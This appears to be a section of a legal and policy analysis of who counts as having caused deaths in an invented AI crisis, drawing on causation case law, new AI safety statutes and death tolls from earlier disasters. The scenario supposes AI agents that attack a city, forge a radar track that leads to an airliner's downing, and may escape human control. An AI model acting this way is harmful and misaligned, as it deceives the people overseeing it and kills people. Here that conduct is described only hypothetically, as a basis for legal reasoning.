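Pagett's lawyers argued that nobody should be guilty of homicide unless he or an accomplice did the act that immediately caused the death. The judges found no basis for this rule. According to the summary in *Pagett, Regina v*, the accused's act need not be the sole or even the main cause, as long as it contributed significantly to the death. A later act by someone else relieves him of responsibility only if it was "so independent of the act of the accused" that the law should treat it as the cause instead.

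The officers' shots were not independent in that sense, because Pagett had made them necessary by firing. The Supreme Court of Ireland's *Jonathan Dunne v The Director of Public Prosecutions* (2016) draws two rules from the judgment. A reasonable act of self-preservation does not break the chain of causation if the accused's own act brought it about, and neither does an act done to carry out a legal duty.

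The missile crew in the invented case is in much the same position as the officers. It could not see the passengers, and it fired to stop what looked like an attack. But Pagett really was shooting at the police, while the airliner threatened nobody. English law judges self-defence on the facts as the defender honestly believed them, so a reasonable mistake would probably not break the chain of causation. The shutdown fits the rule about legal duty better, but only if officials had a duty, or at least a power, to cut the electricity. Colgan and colleagues doubt that American officials could do so both quickly and lawfully.

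### When the response is a bad one

Pagett's rule covers reasonable responses, but officials in the invented case forgot the generators that would have saved 100 patients. Similarly, when doctors treat a wounded person badly, courts rarely excuse the attacker. The Supreme Court of Ireland reviewed these cases in *Dunne*. In *R v Smith* (1959), one soldier stabbed another in a barracks. The men carrying the victim to the medical station dropped him twice, and the court called his treatment there "thoroughly bad". With a blood transfusion he would have had a 75% chance of survival. The court still held that the stabbing was the cause of death, because the wound was an operating cause when the victim died.

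The attacker would escape liability for the death only if the wound had become "merely the setting in which another cause operates". That happened in *R v Jordan* (1956), where the wound had mainly healed when doctors gave the patient a drug he had already shown he could not tolerate. By this standard, forgetting the generators would be a serious failure but would probably not relieve whoever was behind the attack of liability. Deaths from a shutdown that officials left in place for a month after the agents were gone would be more like *Jordan*.

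An attacker also can't use the victim's unusual fragility as a defence. In *R v Blaue* (1975), a stabbed woman refused a blood transfusion because she was a Jehovah's Witness, and the court held that violent people must take their victims as they find them. The same rule would presumably apply to a patient whose ventilator had no battery. In *Dunne*, a man was shot, lived for two years in a vegetative state, and died of pneumonia after his doctors, with his father's agreement, had ruled out putting him on a ventilator. The court held that the shooting caused his death. If a hospital had to ration ventilators during a blackout, that would probably not break the chain of causation either.

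Two people can each be a legal cause of the same death, so officials could still face a negligence claim after a finding that the attack killed the patients. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, has ruled separately on how well states planned their rescue operations.

### Free and informed choices

The chain of causation breaks when an adult freely chooses to do the fatal act, knowing what it involves. According to *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008), another resident of Simon Kennedy's hostel asked him for "a bit to make him sleep". Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for the man, who injected himself and soon stopped breathing. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quashed Kennedy's conviction for manslaughter. It held that a supplier in his position is never guilty of manslaughter if the person who takes the drug is a fully informed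 and responsible adult.

The judges reasoned that the criminal law assumes free will. Kennedy made the injection possible, but he did not cause the other man to choose it. The judges recognised exceptions for the young and vulnerable, and for duress, necessity, deception and mistake. Most responders in an AI crisis would fall under one of these exceptions. Officials who cut the power to stop further killing act out of necessity, but a police chief who uses the confusion to shoot a rival makes a free choice.

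Deception is the most relevant exception because AI agents can forge evidence. English judges have recently disagreed about how far this exception extends. Benjamin Field pretended to love Peter Farquhar, a 69-year-old retired teacher, and persuaded him to change his will. Field then gave him strong whisky, intending him to die. A jury convicted Field of murder in 2019. Appeal judges upheld the conviction in 2021, partly because Farquhar did not know that Field wanted him dead.

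In *R v. Benjamin Field* (2026), the Court of Appeal rejected that reasoning. Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky, which he often did, and there was no evidence that the deception had led him to drink it. The judges contrasted him with a weak swimmer who enters the water only because a false friend has promised to rescue him. They also found that the trial judge had never asked the jury to decide whether Field had secretly given Farquhar the sedative found in his body. They ruled the conviction unsafe, ordered a retrial and gave the prosecution leave to appeal to the Supreme Court, which could still change the rule.

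The missile crew is closer to the swimmer than to Farquhar. It fired because of the forged track, and the forgery concerned the fact that made the shot seem right. On either view in *Field*, the crew did not make an informed choice to kill 60 passengers. The officers who ordered the strike on the data centre did make an informed choice, since nobody had deceived them about the building. To keep the chain of causation intact, a prosecutor would have to rely on necessity or on the officers' duty to defend the public.

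The law is less clear when the response is predictable but unlawful. In 2007 Armel Gnango and another gunman fired at each other in a London car park, and the other man's bullet killed Magda Pniewska, a care worker walking home. In *R v Gnango* (2011), the UK Supreme Court restored Gnango's murder conviction, mainly because the two men had agreed to shoot and be shot at. Lord Clarke thought a jury could also have found that Gnango caused the return fire, since it was "the very thing that might have been expected". Lord Dyson replied that if the other gunman had acted freely and deliberately, his shot broke the chain of causation. The jury had never considered the question, so the judges did not settle it. If air force officers had bombed the data centre unlawfully, the attacker would still be responsible under Lord Clarke's view, but the officers might be the only legal cause under Lord Dyson's.

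### The American split on felony murder

The rule that Pagett's lawyers wanted exists in many American states, as part of the law of *felony murder*. Under this doctrine, someone who commits a dangerous felony such as robbery can be guilty of murder if a person dies, even if he never meant to kill. States differ on whether the doctrine covers deaths that the police or a robbery victim cause by shooting back.

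Most states that have decided the question follow the *agency rule*, which limits felony murder to killings by the felon or an accomplice. In *Commonwealth v. Redline* (1958), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court overturned a robber's murder conviction because a policeman had shot and killed the other robber as the two fled. The court reasoned that a killing by someone resisting a robbery does not further the robbery. In 1970, the court also applied the rule to the death of an innocent person.

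Other states follow the *proximate-cause rule*, under which a felon is responsible for any death that foreseeably results from the felony, whoever fires the shot. In *People v. Lowery* (1997), the defendant, Lowery, tried to rob someone at gunpoint. His victim got hold of a gun and fired at him as he ran away, but killed a passerby, Norma Sargent. The Illinois Supreme Court held that Lowery could be guilty of her murder, because victims can be expected to resist.

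Suppose a criminal had sent the agents into the invented city, and his crime was serious enough for the doctrine to apply. Under the agency rule, he could be guilty of felony murder for the 30 machine deaths but not for the 190 response deaths. Under the proximate-cause rule, he could be guilty of all 220 if a jury found each kind of response foreseeable. This choice is similar to the one between the narrowest and broadest rules for counting the dead, but here it could determine how many murders a prosecutor can charge.

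A serious argument for the agency rule is that a robber has little control over how well a policeman shoots. Without the rule, two robbers who behave identically may face very different charges because one victim was armed. But the rule also benefits an attacker who arranges for others to do the killing, as agents would if they forged a track so that soldiers would shoot down an airliner. Prosecutors in agency-rule states can still charge murder on another basis, such as extreme recklessness, but they would then have to prove the attacker's state of mind.

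### Rescuers who die

Some of the people who die in the response to a crisis are the responders themselves. In *Wagner v. International Railway* (1921), two cousins were riding a crowded electric railway car near Buffalo, New York. The conductor had left the doors open, and when the car lurched on a high trestle, Herbert Wagner fell out. After the car stopped, Arthur Wagner walked back along the trestle in the dark to look for his cousin, lost his footing and fell too. He sued the railway for his injuries. The trial judge told the jurors, in effect, that Arthur could recover only if the conductor had invited him onto the trestle and accompanied him with a light. The jurors found for the railway.

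New York's highest court ordered a new trial. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that "danger invites rescue" and held that a company whose negligence endangers one person also owes a duty to whoever comes to help. This duty applied even though Arthur had time to think before he went. Later courts have combined this rule with the older one on self-preservation. In *New York Cent. R. Co. v. Brown* (1933), the Sixth Circuit held that an intervening act does not break the chain of causation if it is "a normal reaction to the stimulus of a situation created by negligence".

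An electrician who died while trying to restore power to a clinic during the shutdown would be a rescuer in Cardozo's sense, so his family could sue the developer. They would still have to prove that the developer was negligent, because the doctrine deals only with the rescuer's choice to act. The doctrine was also not designed for people whom a rescuer accidentally kills, though the broader wording in *Brown* might cover some of them.

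Criminal courts can be less willing to attribute a death to the first cause. Decisis' *Manslaughter conviction quashed* describes an Irish case in which a man escaped a burning building, went back in and died from the smoke. The appeal judges held that his return broke the chain of causation between the arson and his death because he had acted independently after reaching safety. The summary does not mention any rescue attempt, which might have changed the result. A resident who left the invented city and returned for her belongings would be in a similar position.

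### The German ruling on hijacked airliners

The cases so far concern blame for deaths that have already happened. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had to decide whether a state may authorise such deaths in advance. A law passed after the September 11 attacks allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if someone was about to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop it. The court declared this provision void on 15 February 2006.

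One ground was the division of powers, because the constitution did not allow the federal government to use military weapons in this kind of disaster relief. The better known ground was human dignity. The court held that a state that shot down a hijacked airliner would treat the passengers and crew as mere objects in an operation to save others. They would already be victims of the hijackers, unable to influence what happened to them, and the state would deliberately kill them.

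The government's supporters replied that passengers accept the risk when they board, that those on a hijacked plane have become part of a weapon, and that they would die within minutes anyway. The court called the idea of consent an unrealistic fiction and held that describing people as part of a weapon treats them as things. It also held that a life has the same protection however short it is likely to be. Officials could also rarely be sure of the facts, because they would have only minutes to decide and would know little about what was happening in the cabin, where the passengers might still overpower the hijackers.

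The court had no such objection to shooting down an unmanned aircraft, or one with only attackers on board. Attackers can be held to the consequences of their own choices, and an unmanned aircraft carries nobody whose dignity is at stake. But the provision was void for these cases too, because the problem with federal powers remained. In 2012 the full court relaxed its view of those powers and accepted that the armed forces may use military weapons in exceptional catastrophes, but it did not overturn the reasoning about passengers.

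The decision also left open two questions that matter for a crisis with AI. The judges did not say whether a pilot who shot down an occupied airliner anyway would be guilty of a crime. They also did not decide whether the state could demand greater sacrifices from people when an attack threatened to destroy the political community. A government facing an AI that might end human control would surely rely on the fact that the second question was left open.

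In the invented case, the ruling bears most directly on the strike on the data centre. Officers knew that staff were inside and killed them to save others. If the staff had left first, the building would have been more like an unmanned aircraft. Under this reasoning, police could also justify destroying an infected self-driving bus much more easily if it was empty. The ruling is less relevant to the missile crew, whose officer did not knowingly choose to sacrifice passengers, and to the shutdown, which was not directed at the patients. If the data centre strike had taken place in an armed conflict, the law of war would also apply, as it does to the strike at Minab.

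### If the first actor is software

No court can convict an AI agent, so there may be no one to charge in Pagett's position. If a person instructed or hijacked the agents, a prosecutor could charge that person and treat the agents much like Pagett's shotgun. If nobody did, the causal chain has to start earlier and has one more step. A developer releases the agents, the agents attack the city, officials respond, and people die.

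A developer's lawyer might argue that the agents' decision to attack broke the chain of causation before any responder acted, but this looks weak under *Kennedy*, which concerns informed adults of sound mind. If software is not a responsible person, its act is hardly a free and informed choice in the legal sense. The developer would also struggle to treat its agents as independent actors on causation if it had denied they were moral agents when arguing about blame. It could still argue that the attack was so extraordinary that the law should treat it like a freak natural event, though the incidents of 2026 would weaken that argument.

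But causation alone does not make anyone guilty. In England, a developer that never intended to kill or seriously injure anyone could not be guilty of murder, and manslaughter by gross negligence would require a serious and obvious risk of death and a truly exceptional failure to deal with it. American felony murder requires a felony, and releasing a product carelessly is not usually one. An unbroken chain of causation could therefore lead from the developer to all 220 deaths without anyone at the developer having committed a crime.

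The responders, unlike the machine, can stand trial. This imbalance did not exist in *Pagett*, where the jury could convict a violent man and the prosecution could treat the officers as witnesses. In England a jury may find that someone intended a death if it was a virtually certain result of his act and he knew it. An official who had a list of unprotected ventilator patients when she cut the power could come close to meeting that test. Necessity has generally been no defence to murder in England since 1884, when judges convicted two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy. A prosecution seems unlikely, but an emergency statute that clearly authorised the shutdown would protect her much better than the general law does.

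Families would have a better chance in civil court, where they do not have to prove intent. Governments have begun to write duties for AI developers that depend on how many people a system harms.

### Which deaths count under the new AI laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to plan for "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The risk must involve the model doing one of several things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

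A response death can count under this wording because "materially contribute" does not require the model to be the only cause or the last one. The phrase would probably cover the ventilator patient whose power both the agents and the officials cut, even though the but-for test fails in that case. But the definition excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. Legislators probably had the government's own use of AI in mind, though a literal reading might also exclude people the military killed in response to an attack. The table applies these readings to the invented case.

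| Deaths counted | Total | More than 50? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine deaths only | 30 | No |
| Every death to which the attack materially contributed | 220 | Yes |
| The same, leaving out the airliner and the strike as lawful federal acts | 150 | Yes |
| The same, also leaving out a shutdown that federal officials ordered | 30 | No |

Serious injuries also count towards the 50, and crashes that killed 30 people would very likely injure more than 20 others, so the threshold is less sensitive to response deaths than the table suggests. The reading would matter more if the agents hurt almost nobody and the response did nearly all the harm. SB 53 also requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number. A single machine death would be enough, but a single response death is less certain to qualify because this requirement uses "causing" rather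 than "materially contribute".

The *Guide to the RAISE Act* describes an earlier version of New York's law, in which "critical harm" meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people that a model had caused or materially enabled. The 2025 bill counted harm by an intervening human actor only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The last requirement went further than *Pagett*, under which it does not matter whether the first actor could have prevented the response by better design. These conditions would have mattered here because the machine deaths and the airliner deaths total only 90, below the threshold of 100.

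The final law appears to omit the clause. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that a compromise replaced much of the bill with text similar to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, lists the exclusions from the law's definition of catastrophic risk. They cover information already public, lawful federal activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". None of them concerns human intervention. Response deaths would therefore count in New York much as they do in California once the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

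New York and California differ more on how quickly developers must report an incident. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), New York allows 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death. In the invented crisis, officials would receive a report made within 72 hours while the power was still off, and could learn from it that agents able to forge data were involved. A report after 15 days would help only the inquiry. Neither deadline compensates the families. The attorney general enforces the New York law, and IRMI notes that it creates no private right of action, so the victims cannot sue under it.

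The European Union's AI Act has the broadest wording. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to a single person's death, serious harm to health, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, among other harms. "Indirectly" seems to have been written for cases where a human decision comes between the AI system and the harm. The European Commission's draft guidance gives the example of a doctor who harms a patient after relying on an AI system's wrong reading of a scan. The airliner deaths fit that pattern well. The shutdown deaths probably count too, although the officials were reacting to the agents' attack rather than relying on the agents' advice.

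A European regulator would thus have the least reason to argue over who caused which deaths, since the incident is reportable in any case. But the Act's definition only determines when a company must report, not whether it is liable for the deaths. A report that an AI system "indirectly" led to 190 of them would not show that the company was at fault for any.

### Percentages from a jury

A jury that awards damages often has to divide responsibility for a death among several parties. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami divided it between a driver and the company that made his car. One night in April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the company's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was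 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot was on the accelerator, overriding the car's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million in total.

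In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal, so a higher court could still reduce the award or change the result.

The verdict shows how a court gets shares that add up to exactly 100%, which the but-for test cannot do, although McGee was not a responder and the crash was not a response death. Jurors compare how badly the parties behaved, rather than calculating how many deaths each factor would have caused alone, and the law requires their percentages to add up. They give no reasons for the figures, and another jury might have chosen 50% for each side. Mock-juror studies can test how much such judgements vary, which a single verdict cannot.

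McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial and was not a defendant, but the jury could still assign him a share of the fault. Florida juries can assign fault to absent people and companies. Because software is neither a person nor a company, the jury in a lawsuit over the invented crisis could not assign the agents 40% of the fault for the shutdown deaths. It would have to divide all the fault among humans and organisations, such as the developer, the business that ran the agents, and the officials.

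Families could lose much of their compensation if a jury assigns part of the fault to officials. Governments are often immune from lawsuits over policy decisions in an emergency, and in states where each defendant pays only its own percentage of the damages, the developer would not have to cover the officials' share. If a jury valued a patient's death at $5 million and assigned 60% of the fault to immune officials and 40% to the developer, the family would receive $2 million. The developer's lawyers would therefore have a strong incentive to describe the shutdown as reckless, even if it had saved hundreds of lives.

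## Death counts and inquiries after earlier crises

Before a jury can put a value on a patient's death, someone has to establish that the shutdown contributed to it. In the United States, this is usually done by a medical examiner or coroner, who investigates sudden and violent deaths. Since the 1990s, American and Japanese officials have had formal ways to record deaths that a disaster causes indirectly. The European Court of Human Rights has also reviewed rescues in which the rescuers killed hostages. These earlier crises show how well such counts and inquiries work in practice, although none of them involved AI.

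### How American officials certify a disaster death

*A Reference Guide for Certification of Deaths* (2017), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), divides disaster deaths into two kinds. A *direct death* comes from the force of the disaster or its immediate consequences, such as flying debris or radiation. An *indirect death* is one to which unsafe or unhealthy conditions contributed, whether they arose before, during or after the disaster.

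The certifier first checks official warnings and declarations to confirm that a disaster took place. She then asks whether its forces killed the person. If they did not, she asks whether displacement, property damage, stress or the loss of a service such as electricity or health care contributed to the death. If the disaster killed the person or contributed in any of these ways, she writes its name and type on the certificate. For difficult cases, CDC's *Determining and Completing Certificates for Disaster-Related Deaths* (2024) suggests a but-for test, which asks whether the person would have died when they did if the disaster had not happened.

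A small detail can change whether a death is classed as direct or indirect. If a man running for shelter from a tornado falls on the stairs and dies, his death is indirect, but it could be direct if the wind made him fall. In one of the guide's examples, a 59-year-old woman with emphysema died three days after Hurricane Sandy blacked out her region. A generator running in her house had filled it with carbon monoxide. The certifier records the hurricane on her death certificate, although somebody's decision to run the generator indoors came between the storm and her death.

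The distinction between direct and indirect deaths does not match the one between machine deaths and response deaths, though the two are easy to confuse. If the agents in the invented case cut the power to a ventilator and the patient dies, the death is a machine death. A certifier would probably call it indirect, because the patient died from the loss of a utility. If officials cut the power instead, the death is a response death, but the certificate could be the same. An inquiry could tell the two deaths apart only if the certifier had also recorded who cut the power, which the certifier might not know.

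The deaths on the airliner and at the data centre would be harder to classify. The guide's list of common indirect circumstances includes evacuation, riots and accidents during the clean-up, but not a crew firing a missile by mistake. CDC advises certifiers to mention the disaster if they think it played any role. Certifiers who followed that advice would probably name the attack on all 220 certificates. The certificates would then support the broadest count of the AI's victims but help little with the two narrower counts.

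### Fukushima and the cost of evacuation

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake off north-eastern Japan caused a tsunami that disabled the cooling systems of the Fukushima No. 1 nuclear plant. Officials told people within 3 km of the plant to leave that evening. Within a day they extended the order to 20 km.

Japan counts direct and indirect deaths from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami separately. Jiji Press' *2,519 Still Unaccounted for 15 Yrs after Huge Quake, Tsunami* (2026) gives the police count of 15,901 deaths, including 1,614 in Fukushima prefecture. According to Adnkronos' *26,000 People Still Evacuated 15 Years after Tohoku Triple Disaster* (2026), the Reconstruction Agency had recognised another 3,810 deaths from indirect causes by the end of 2025. More than 2,300 of these were in Fukushima, where indirect deaths now outnumber direct ones.

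Some official summaries combine the two groups. An overview from the Foreign Press Center Japan (2026) gives a single toll of 19,782, with a note that it includes disaster-related deaths. That figure alone does not show that about a fifth of the dead had survived the waves.

The count of indirect deaths depends on applications for condolence payments. Jiji Press' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026) describes how a bereaved family applies to its local government and supplies medical certificates that trace how the person's condition worsened. If the local government accepts that the disaster contributed to the death, it pays 5 million yen for a main breadwinner or 2.5 million for anyone else, and the death enters the count. Nobody investigates a death unless someone applies. Fumiyasu Zaima, a lawyer who has served on a review committee, says that this method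 has limits and that the paperwork is a heavy burden. People who died without close relatives are presumably the most likely to be missing from the count.

There are no national criteria for these decisions. A government official told Jiji Press that fixed standards could get in the way of "flexible judgment on the front lines", so the government publishes sample cases and court rulings instead. Two towns could therefore decide similar cases differently. This process has an advantage over a purely statistical estimate because someone has looked at each death and heard how it happened.

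Not all of the 3,810 were response deaths. The category covers people whose injuries from the disaster got worse, as well as those whose illnesses worsened under the strain of evacuation, whether they had fled the water or the radiation. Miyagi and Iwate, which the tsunami hit harder, have each recognised about one indirect death for every ten direct ones. At that rate Fukushima would have about 160, less than a tenth of its actual total, which suggests that the nuclear evacuation added many deaths. The comparison is rough because the prefectures' committees may differ in strictness, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

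Deaths from radiation are very few by comparison. In 2018 the Japanese government accepted, for workers' compensation purposes, that radiation had caused one plant worker's fatal lung cancer. A United Nations scientific committee reported in 2021 finding no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation from the accident.

The low radiation toll doesn't show that the evacuation saved nobody, because most people had left. To judge the evacuation, researchers have to estimate how many people would have died if they had stayed. John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson of Stanford University did this in 2012 and concluded that the evacuation had prevented at most 245 deaths from radiation. About 600 people had by then died in connection with the evacuation, and officials have since recognised more than 2,000 such deaths. A British team led by Ian Waddington concluded in 2017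 that the long-term relocation of some 160,000 people had not been justified, because most of them would have lost little life expectancy by staying.

These estimates depend on how much radiation escaped, which officials did not know when they ordered the evacuation. Two weeks into the accident, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission sent the prime minister a worst-case scenario in which people as far as 250 km away, including those in Tokyo, might have to leave or be allowed to leave if they chose. An evacuation can be reasonable given the evidence at the time and still cause more deaths than it prevents.

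The evacuation also involved several decisions, though the two sides argue about it as if it were one. Healthy families could leave for a few days at little risk. Patients at Futaba Hospital, a few kilometres from the plant, spent hours on buses without proper medical care, and dozens died during or soon after the move. In 2013, Shuhei Nomura and colleagues found that the risk of dying among elderly people evacuated from five nursing homes had risen to about 2.7 times its earlier level. The risk varied widely between the homes, which suggests that how staff carried out the move mattered. The case against the evacuation is therefore strongest for frail patients whom officials could have sheltered until nurses and proper transport arrived. It is also fairly strong for the years of relocation that followed, but weak for the first few days of the general evacuation.

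The same distinctions would apply to a power cut. Officials might be right to cut a region's power for five days but wrong to include the street with the nursing home. A cut that was justified on the first day might also no longer be justified by the fourth.

Japanese courts have also considered whether the plant's operator, TEPCO, was responsible for deaths in the evacuation. In 2014 a court in Fukushima ordered it to pay about 49 million yen to the family of Hamako Watanabe, who had killed herself after evacuating. Three former executives stood trial for criminal negligence over the deaths of 44 people, mostly patients from Futaba Hospital. The courts acquitted them because the executives could not have foreseen such a large tsunami, not because other people had ordered the evacuation. The Supreme Court made the outcome final in 2025. An AI developer accused over the shutdown deaths might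 have a similar defence if it could not have foreseen the crisis.

### Hurricane Maria and excess deaths

A change of method multiplied Puerto Rico's official death toll from Hurricane Maria by 46. The hurricane struck the island, a US territory, on 20 September 2017 and left much of it without power for months. Axios' *Hurricane Maria's official death count raised to 2,975 after study* (2018) reports that the governor raised the toll from 64 to 2,975 in August 2018. The new figure was an estimate of *excess deaths*, the number above what researchers would have expected without the hurricane.

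The revised toll came from George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*, which the governor had commissioned. The first toll was low mainly because officials had counted only deaths they could attribute directly to the storm, such as drownings. The CDC procedure would have captured many indirect deaths, but most doctors had no formal training in completing death certificates and did not know how to certify a death in a disaster. Some who did see the guidelines were reluctant to name the hurricane because the judgement seemed subjective or because they were worried about liability. For example, a doctor at a hospital whose generator had failed would have an obvious reason to write only "heart failure".

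The researchers built a statistical model of the island's monthly deaths from July 2010 to August 2017 that allowed for age, sex, season and the wealth of each municipality. The model predicted 13,633 deaths from September 2017 to February 2018. The register contained 16,608, so the excess was 2,975, with a 95% confidence interval of 2,658 to 3,290. The interval accounts for chance and uncertainty in the model, provided that the model's assumptions are right.

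One of these assumptions concerns people who left. The researchers estimated that the island lost about 8% of its population during the six months. Suppose a town normally has 1,000 deaths in a season and 8% of its people move away. If those who left were typical of the town, we should expect 920 deaths, so a count of 1,000 would look normal but include 80 excess deaths. Residents who left and died elsewhere would not appear in the island's register.

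Other researchers reached very different totals. Harvard researchers surveyed a few thousand households about deaths and extrapolated to the whole island (discussed in Snopes, 2018). KFF Health News' *After The Hurricane, Enduring Pain* lists several other estimates, including the New York Times' figure of 1,052. Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, compared the number of deaths with the number in the same months a year earlier.

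| Who counted | Period | Method | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rican government | To August 2018 | Deaths attributed directly to the storm | 64 |
| George Washington University | September–October 2017 | Model allowing for migration | 1,271 |
| George Washington University | September 2017–February 2018 | The same model | 2,975 |
| Harvard researchers | Landfall to end of 2017 | Household survey | 4,645 (793 to 8,498) |
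| Cowan and colleagues | 13 September 2017–31 March 2018 | Difference from the previous year | 1,650 |

The Harvard figure became famous, but its interval is so wide that it is compatible with almost all the other estimates. Cowan and colleagues cover a slightly longer period than the university's study but find a much smaller increase, 1,650, partly because they don't adjust for people who had left. The university's estimate seems the most reliable of these, since it uses the full death register and adjusts for migration.

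The toll also depends on the period counted. By the same model, it was 1,271 at the end of October and more than twice that by the end of February. *Mortality caused by tropical cyclones in the United States* finds that death rates in American states stay above normal for 172 months after a storm, or more than 14 years, and that an average storm leads to about 37 additional deaths per 100,000 residents in that time. So much else happens in 14 years that it is hard to be confident about the storm's role, though the increase did not appear when the researchers assigned storms at random as a check.

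A longer period can also reduce the count. Suppose that 40 of the 120 patients killed in the invented shutdown were so ill that they would have died within six months anyway. A count covering only the five days would include them, but a six-month count would not, because the model's prediction of deaths without the shutdown would already include those 40. The six-month count would show 180 excess deaths in the region instead of 220, even though the shutdown killed those 40 patients too.

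Excess deaths are the difference between two totals, so nobody can tell which deaths were the excess ones. About 18% of the deaths in Puerto Rico during the six months were excess deaths. The death of a woman with diabetes in November may have been one of them, or she might have died that month anyway. Cowan and colleagues found that deaths from heart disease, Alzheimer's disease, diabetes and sepsis had all increased, while deaths from cancer had fallen by 126. These figures show which causes of death increased, but not why. The woman's insulin may have spoiled because the storm brought down a power line, because the electricity company was slow to repair it, or because no one delivered a generator from a warehouse.

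For an AI crisis, an excess count would estimate how many more people died with both the attack and the response than would have died with neither. It would not estimate how many would have died with only the attack or only the response, which the sharing rules discussed earlier also need. It could not show how many people the agents killed, or how many the shutdown killed or saved. It would also subtract any deaths the crisis happened to prevent, for instance because fewer people were driving.

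The two methods therefore serve different purposes. George Washington University recommends monitoring excess deaths to measure a disaster quickly and keeping a separate count of deaths that investigators have confirmed as attributable to it. Families need deaths to be confirmed individually because a death certificate can qualify them for federal help with funeral costs, according to the CDC. A government can't use a statistical total of 2,975 to decide which families to pay, because the total doesn't identify the people whose deaths the disaster caused.

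### Hostage rescues in Moscow, Beslan and Be'eri

Investigators can disagree about who killed the hostages in a rescue, even though they usually know who was in danger and who used force. They disagreed after the siege of the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow, where more than 40 Chechen separatists took more than 900 people hostage on 23 October 2002. The separatists placed explosives and 18 suicide bombers in the building and demanded that Russian troops leave Chechnya.

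Early on 26 October, security forces pumped a narcotic gas into the auditorium and, once it took effect, stormed the building. They shot most of the suicide bombers while they were unconscious. More than 730 hostages survived. According to Odynova (2011), in *Strasbourg Awards Dubrovka Hostages $1.6M*, 130 people died in the siege, most from the effects of the gas and only a handful shot by the separatists.

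Russian officials denied that the gas had caused the deaths of 125 hostages. Their experts found no "direct causal link" and described the dead as weakened by the siege or already seriously ill. In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights called it "unthinkable" that 125 people of different ages had died almost simultaneously, in the same place, from their existing health problems. None had died of such causes in the three days before. The court accepted that one or two deaths might have been natural but held that the gas was a primary cause of many of the others. It inferred this from the pattern of deaths, much as researchers do when they count excess deaths, without having to establish what killed each person.

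The official figures also show how the way deaths are classified can make a rescue look more successful. The government told the court that 677 hostages went to hospital, but it classed 21 of them as beyond saving when they arrived. Seven of the remaining 656 died, and the government put the hospital death rate at 0.9%. If the 21 are included, 28 of the 677 died, or about 4%. The higher rate would not show that the hospitals were at fault, because the delay may have occurred before the hostages arrived.

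The court then judged the decision to use the gas separately from the rescue that followed. Normally a state may use lethal force only when it is "absolutely necessary". The judges relaxed that standard for the assault because the officials had very little time, did not control the building and faced well-armed attackers who could kill everyone inside. An examination of the explosives after the siege found that setting them all off would have killed or seriously injured most of the people in the auditorium. The judges held that using the gas did not violate the hostages' right to life.

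The court looked more strictly at the evacuation and medical care, where officials had more control and more time to prepare. Hospitals had prepared for bullet and blast wounds. Rescue workers had brought bulldozers and cranes in case the building collapsed, and nobody had told them about the gas. Two ambulance officials said that the mass evacuation began at about seven o'clock, at least an hour and a half after the gas entered the hall. At one hospital, a doctor found 32 people piled on top of each other in a city bus, six of them already dead. The court ruled that Russia had violated the right to life by planning the rescue badly, and again by failing to investigate it properly.

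This approach suits the shutdown in the invented case well. Like the gas, a power cut is meant to stop the attackers but also harms people who need help to reach them in time. A court could accept that officials had to cut the power and still hold the state responsible for sending no generators. The ruling would not clear the attackers. The European Court judges states, and a criminal court could use reasoning like that in *Pagett* to treat the hostage-takers as a cause of the same deaths.

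The European Court of Human Rights was less tolerant of the weapons that Russian forces used at Beslan. In September 2004, attackers held more than 1,000 people in a school there for three days. After explosions in the crowded gymnasium, security forces fired a tank gun, grenade launchers and flamethrowers. More than 330 people died, including more than 180 children. In *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017), the court again considered the decision to use force separately from how the forces carried it out. The judges accepted that the attackers' violence had justified lethal force. But troops could not direct these weapons at the attackers without also hitting the hostages among them, so the judges held that Russia had used force indiscriminately and violated the right to life. They also faulted the authorities for doing too little about warnings of an attack.

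The two rulings differ partly because most people could survive the gas if help arrived, while a child next to an exploding grenade had little chance whatever the doctors did. In the invented case, the strike on the data centre resembles Beslan more than the shutdown does. Officers would have to show that they could not have stopped the agents by more precise means, such as cutting the building's cables.

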